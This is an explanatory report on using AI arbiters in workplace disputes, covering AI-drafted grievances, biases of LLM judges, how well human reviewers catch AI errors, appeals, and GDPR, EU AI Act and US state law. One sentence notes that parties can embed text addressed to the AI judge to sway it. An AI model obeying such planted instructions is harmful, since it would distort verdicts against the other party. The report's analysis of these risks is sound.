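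The headline of another report, Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*, makes the finding sound broader than it is, because the third is a share of only the employers whose disputes had increased. Gallagher sells insurance, and its spokesperson used the survey to suggest that managers speak to their broker. Both reports cite the 537,000 employment tribunal claims open in June 2026 as further evidence of the problem, but 467,000 of those were multiple claims, which groups of workers bring against the same employer. Individual complaints written with a chatbot are therefore unlikely to explain most of the backlog.

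Other surveys have similar sponsors. WorkNest, which sells HR services, surveyed more than 900 HR and business professionals for *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*. The law firm Irwin Mitchell asked 200 HR professionals for *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), and 60 per cent suspected AI in at least one grievance. A suspicion is weak evidence, since some people write formal letters without help. Still, several surveys suggest that workers use AI for grievances, and they probably do, since it is a free tool that writes letters.

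None of this shows whether the complaints are justified. For example, a cleaner who never dared to write to HR may now send a clear account of six months of unpaid overtime with AI's help, and the employer would count it as one more AI-written dispute.

### Does this level the field?

AI verdicts could follow the merits if both sides use equally good tools. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the choice of advocate generally affected verdicts least when Claude faced Gemini, a model of similar strength, and usually most when GPT-5.1 faced GPT-4o, which is about 18 months older. A worker who relies on an old free model against an employer with the newest one might still be at a disadvantage. GPT-4o did better when it saw real lawyers' arguments, which suggests a cheap remedy. A union could give its members a short list of the points that usually matter in a dismissal or overtime case, for the chatbot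 to use in writing their arguments.

AI drafting can also make a complaint worse. Gordon, a lawyer at a firm that advises on employee disputes, writes in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* (2026) that employees' statements used to be short and factual but are now often long and legalistic, with little factual detail. Tim Lang, an employment lawyer, says in The Global Recruiter's *Experts warn employers over growing use of AI in workplace grievances* (2026) that this style can make a complaint look more serious than it is. He advises employers to ignore the terminology and find the core concern.

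An AI arbiter may be swayed by how an argument is presented. Google's guidance warns that AI judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar and formatting, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Subramanian measured a similar effect. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, GPT-5.6 without extra reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33 points.

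Suppose a worker writes, "He copied my stammer at 9.14, before I sent anything." A chatbot might turn this into three pages about a sustained pattern of discriminatory conduct and leave out the time. A judge that rewards length might rate this version higher, and even a careful judge would be missing the one detail that shows who started it.

A party's choice of chatbot could also affect the verdict. AI judges tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no better at avoiding this bias, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). An employer that drafts its letters with the same model the arbiter uses may therefore gain an advantage without knowing it. Parties can also put text in their documents that addresses the AI judge directly, and some models resist this far better than others.

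An employer or arbitration body can test for most of these effects before an AI's verdicts affect anyone's job. It could take 200 old cases and have an AI rewrite one side's statement twice, once in plain English and once in polished legal prose. Someone would have to check that both versions kept the same facts. If the polished version wins 20 more cases than the plain one, the arbiter is rewarding style. The organization could then have each side's statement reduced to a list of claims and supporting documents, let each side correct its own list before the arbiter decides, and run the test again.

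## Can human review and appeal correct AI verdicts?

Nearly every available AI arbiter relies on a person to catch its mistakes. If an AI drafts 1,000 decisions a year and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of those errors lowers the error rate from 10 to 7 per cent. But reviewers also make some correct drafts wrong. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 900 correct drafts, that adds 18 errors and raises the rate to 8.8 per cent. At about 3.3 per cent, the reviewer would add as many errors as they removed.

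Even a reviewer with perfect judgment can reach the wrong verdict if the file is incomplete. A manager who sees only the same three hostile messages the AI saw, and not the mockery that provoked them, could review the AI's draft carefully and still wrongly agree with it.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Medical researchers have some of the clearest figures, because they can compare each answer with an established diagnosis. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

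| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists would have made some of these errors without any suggestion, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully. A manager who hears three disciplinary cases a year probably resembles the inexperienced radiologists more than the experts.

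Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, while those given advice without planted errors scored 85 per cent.

Reviewers may also become less alert as the AI improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A manager who has approved 99 good drafts in a row may not read the hundredth closely. Better AI would still mean fewer errors overall, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

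Research on judges is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of AI in judicial decisions, covers a field trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode the AI. A high override rate is not necessarily good, because judges may be rejecting sound advice. In one laboratory study in the review, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm made alone, so on balance their departures from its advice made their predictions less accurate.

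Some judges did outperform the algorithm. The review suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while weaker judges did not. A manager who knows that two colleagues have a long history might improve on an AI's draft in the same way, or might favour a friend.

### Sixty-six law students and a pile of debt claims

A recent trial at Stanford comes much closer to small claims. When someone sued for a debt never responds, the court is still supposed to check that the claimant's papers meet the legal requirements before it grants the request for judgment. Staff at the main court in Los Angeles review up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each file, which has about 55 pages.

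Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked decisions the court had made without their AI. Of 188 cases in which the court had given judgment, 4 per cent had a defect that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10 per cent, the claimant should have received less money. A random sample of 92 requests included six with defects serious enough for rejection, and the court had granted all six. A fair test of AI-assisted review has to compare it with a baseline like this, in which human reviewers had almost no time.

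The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and links its answer to the supporting lines in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant got about 94 per cent of the requirements right, compared with 88 per cent for those without it, and were about a quarter faster. They noticed that a claimant had asked for too much money in 17 of 18 reviews, compared with 11 of 18 without the assistant. For defects that should have stopped the judgment, the figures were nine out of 11 with the assistant and eight out of 11 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

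Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, a far better result than the radiologists managed. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong about 7 per cent of the time, and students using it about 6 per cent. Catching more than half of its errors should have left fewer than four wrong answers in every 100 if the students had added none of their own. They must therefore have changed correct recommendations to wrong answers in roughly two or three of every 100 cases.

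Part of the assistant's benefit may have come from speed. When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unanswered requirements as satisfied, and slower students would have had more requirements marked this way. An HR system has the same weakness if it sends out any draft a manager hasn't rejected by Friday.

The trial shows that review can work when the questions are factual and the answers appear on a particular page. A reviewer can click a link to see whether the date of the last payment is there, but a link can't settle whether a final written warning was too harsh for someone whose colleague had mocked their stammer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people review AI in real work.

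### What makes reviewers better

One promising change is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first, for example by asking for an initial answer or making them wait for the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. But people tended to like them less, so an employer that chose software by asking managers what they liked might pick a version with which they catch fewer errors.

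Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's verdict can be too slow to accept good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Similarly, a manager who has already written "dismiss" may stick to that answer even when the AI gives good reasons for a warning. An employer could ask a second person to look at the file whenever the manager and the AI disagree.

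Reviewers also need access to the raw record. Earlier experiments had found that an AI's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. Worledge and colleagues designed their links in response to these findings. But a link leads only to what the AI cited, so reviewers need to read the surrounding pages too.

Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the program's choice but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Polish rights group Panoptykon said the reasons included fear of superiors and a lack of time. The plan in Nevada to investigate every referee who disagrees with an AI's draft would create similar pressure.

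Reviewers cannot correct a verdict they never see. Some organisations save time by sending people only the outputs that a system marks as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight therefore depends partly on how the system routes its outputs. Under that arrangement, if an AI confidently misread three hostile messages, the case would not reach the person who might have questioned the reading.

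An employer could test its reviewers by mixing 20 drafts with known errors into a year's 400 real ones and counting how many the managers catch. It would withdraw the planted drafts before any letters went out. If the managers catch six, they match the 30 per cent reviewer in the example above, and the employer should not tell workers that a human check makes the system safe.

### Appeal as a separate check

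An appeal differs from routine review because the losing party starts it and can bring new information. A worker who reads the decision may see at once that half the message thread is missing, which the reviewer had no way to know.

But appeals can correct only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose 70 of 1,000 decisions are still wrong after review, one in five of the people they harm appeals, and half of those appeals succeed. That corrects seven decisions and leaves 63. If everyone harmed had appealed, 35 would remain. Many disciplinary procedures also let only the accused worker appeal, so if an AI wrongly clears a bully, the complainant may have no way to challenge the decision.

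A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are good. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to approve treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans. Insurers fully or partly reversed 82 per cent of the appealed refusals. The patients who appealed probably had better cases than the rest, so most of the other refusals may have been sound. But an insurer would mislead its customers if it cited the 88 per cent of refusals that went unchallenged as proof of accuracy.

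Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. A driver who is cleared after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income, so the first decision needs care even when the appeal process is good.

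The appeal also has to be independent of the first verdict. If the appeal manager reads the AI's draft first, it can influence them just as it influenced the first manager. An appeal would be more useful if the manager began with the full record and the worker's objections, and read the original decision only after reaching a provisional view.

Tribunals and courts often check less than people expect. A British tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim decides whether the employer's investigation, belief and sanction were reasonable, not whether the worker did what the employer alleged. A worker who has only received a warning usually can't bring this claim. American courts generally will not correct an arbitrator's mistakes of fact or law, so when a human signs an award that an AI drafted, as in the American Arbitration Association's system, that human may be the last person able to correct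 it.

### What a losing party needs

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that rules on algorithms concentrate on telling people why a decision went against them, when people who want to challenge it need evidence. To test this, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases with a result, people who got at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109, while those who got none won 1 of 11.

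Stewart acknowledges that this comparison cannot show that evidence causes people to win. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and strong cases attract the money needed to obtain evidence. The classification may also widen the gap, because Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do so. Even so, it is hard to imagine how a worker could show that an AI had ignored part of a thread without knowing what the AI had read.

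To contest a verdict from an AI arbiter, a losing party would need at least the following:

- The record. This means every document the AI read, with a log of anything it asked for and didn't receive. A worker who sees only the verdict cannot know that the file contained three messages out of ten.
- Reasons that refer to the record. "You sent the 9.20 message without provocation" is a claim that the worker can answer with the message from 9.14.
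- The model, its version and its instructions. An update can change who wins, as it did in the disputes between Lemon and its customers, and so can one sentence telling the AI to trust managers.
- A fresh decision-maker who can look at new evidence, change the result and make the employer act on it.

Stewart adds a right to counterfactual interrogation, which means testing the system with altered facts. An American applicant showed how powerful such a test can be after the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her. She sent the same application with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The company's software had been rejecting older applicants automatically, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

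A worker could ask an AI arbiter to judge the same messages with the names and job titles swapped, or with any missing part of the thread restored, to see whether the verdict changes. The employer wouldn't have to reveal how the model works internally. The arbiter would need to run each version many times, because a single changed verdict might be random variation. A worker with no lawyer may not know which fact to change, so a union representative or neutral expert should be able to run the test for them.

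### When does human involvement count?

European courts have already had to decide what counts as real human involvement in an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 generally forbids companies to let software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a specific law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

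Dismissal is clearly serious enough for Article 22 to apply. It is less certain that a final written warning is serious enough, even though one more offence could lead to dismissal.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal used this law to sue Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that a team of its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding, holding that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

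European data-protection guidance requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. A company that relies on human review therefore needs to be able to prove what its reviewers did, which would be hard if its only record were a manager's name and a time stamp.

Both courts ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same days as Uber's. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classified a ride as invalid. The district court held that this was an automated decision with no human involvement and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria. The appeal court also ruled for the drivers on this point. Article 22 can therefore protect workers who lose part of their pay as well as those who lose their jobs.

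The drivers did not immediately get their explanations after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the appeal ruling. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber about €825 million. The fine followed a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, described in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch regulator examined the years 2018 to 2022 and found that software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

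The EU's highest court has also made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human sign off. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI's draft might count as the decision if managers almost always adopt it. No court appears to have applied this to an AI arbiter yet. The Superior Court of Quebec reached a similar conclusion under arbitration law when it annulled the *ARIHQ* award.

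Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can make most decisions by software alone if they tell the person, hear their objections and offer human intervention. The restrictions are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, which could include a worker's mention of a stammer in their defence.

### What European law will require

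The EU AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, these include making decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of work, and monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. They also include helping judges apply the law to facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which takes place outside the courts. Under a recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, alternative dispute resolution is covered when its outcomes have legal effects, and a human must make the final decision. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties by themselves.

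Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a company from these rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not final, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement does not change that purpose. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts decisions in small claims as high-risk. The Commission's *Employment* does the same for a ride-hailing system that sets drivers' pay under formal human oversight, with appeals that rarely change anything.

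Some useful tools would fall outside the strict rules. A program that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, though one that picks out the key arguments might be. AI that reads a judge's finished draft and points out factual questions the judge hasn't addressed would also fall outside them. Judges using it would face much less pressure to accept an AI's first answer, because they decide first. In the case of the three messages, the tool could point out that the draft never mentions what the colleague wrote that morning, if the file included it.

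For high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits, know that people tend to trust machines too much, and can override its output. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and dispute resolution, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, the GDPR is workers' main protection against AI decisions in most of the EU. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the postponement took effect in July 2026.

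People who work through apps are supposed to have stronger rights already. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. They can ask for a written explanation and a human review, and the company has two weeks to reply. The directive also requires the people who oversee the software to have the authority to override it, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Fear of such punishment may have kept Polish clerks from disagreeing with their program.

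EU countries, where about 43 million people work through platforms, had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline. A directive does not normally create duties for a private company until national law does, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to keep relying on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

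### American states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so a worker's rights depend largely on the state. Under California's SB 947, the manager who corroborates an automated disciplinary decision may see only the same incomplete file the system used.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more strictly. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, a business covered by the state's privacy law must notify workers before it uses a system without this involvement to demote, suspend or dismiss them. It must also either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rule does not list lesser sanctions, such as a final written warning. Separate civil rights regulations require California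 employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, which could preserve the record a worker needs.

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about discipline or dismissal, and forbids them to use it in ways that discriminate. It does not entitle workers to have a human review the decision.
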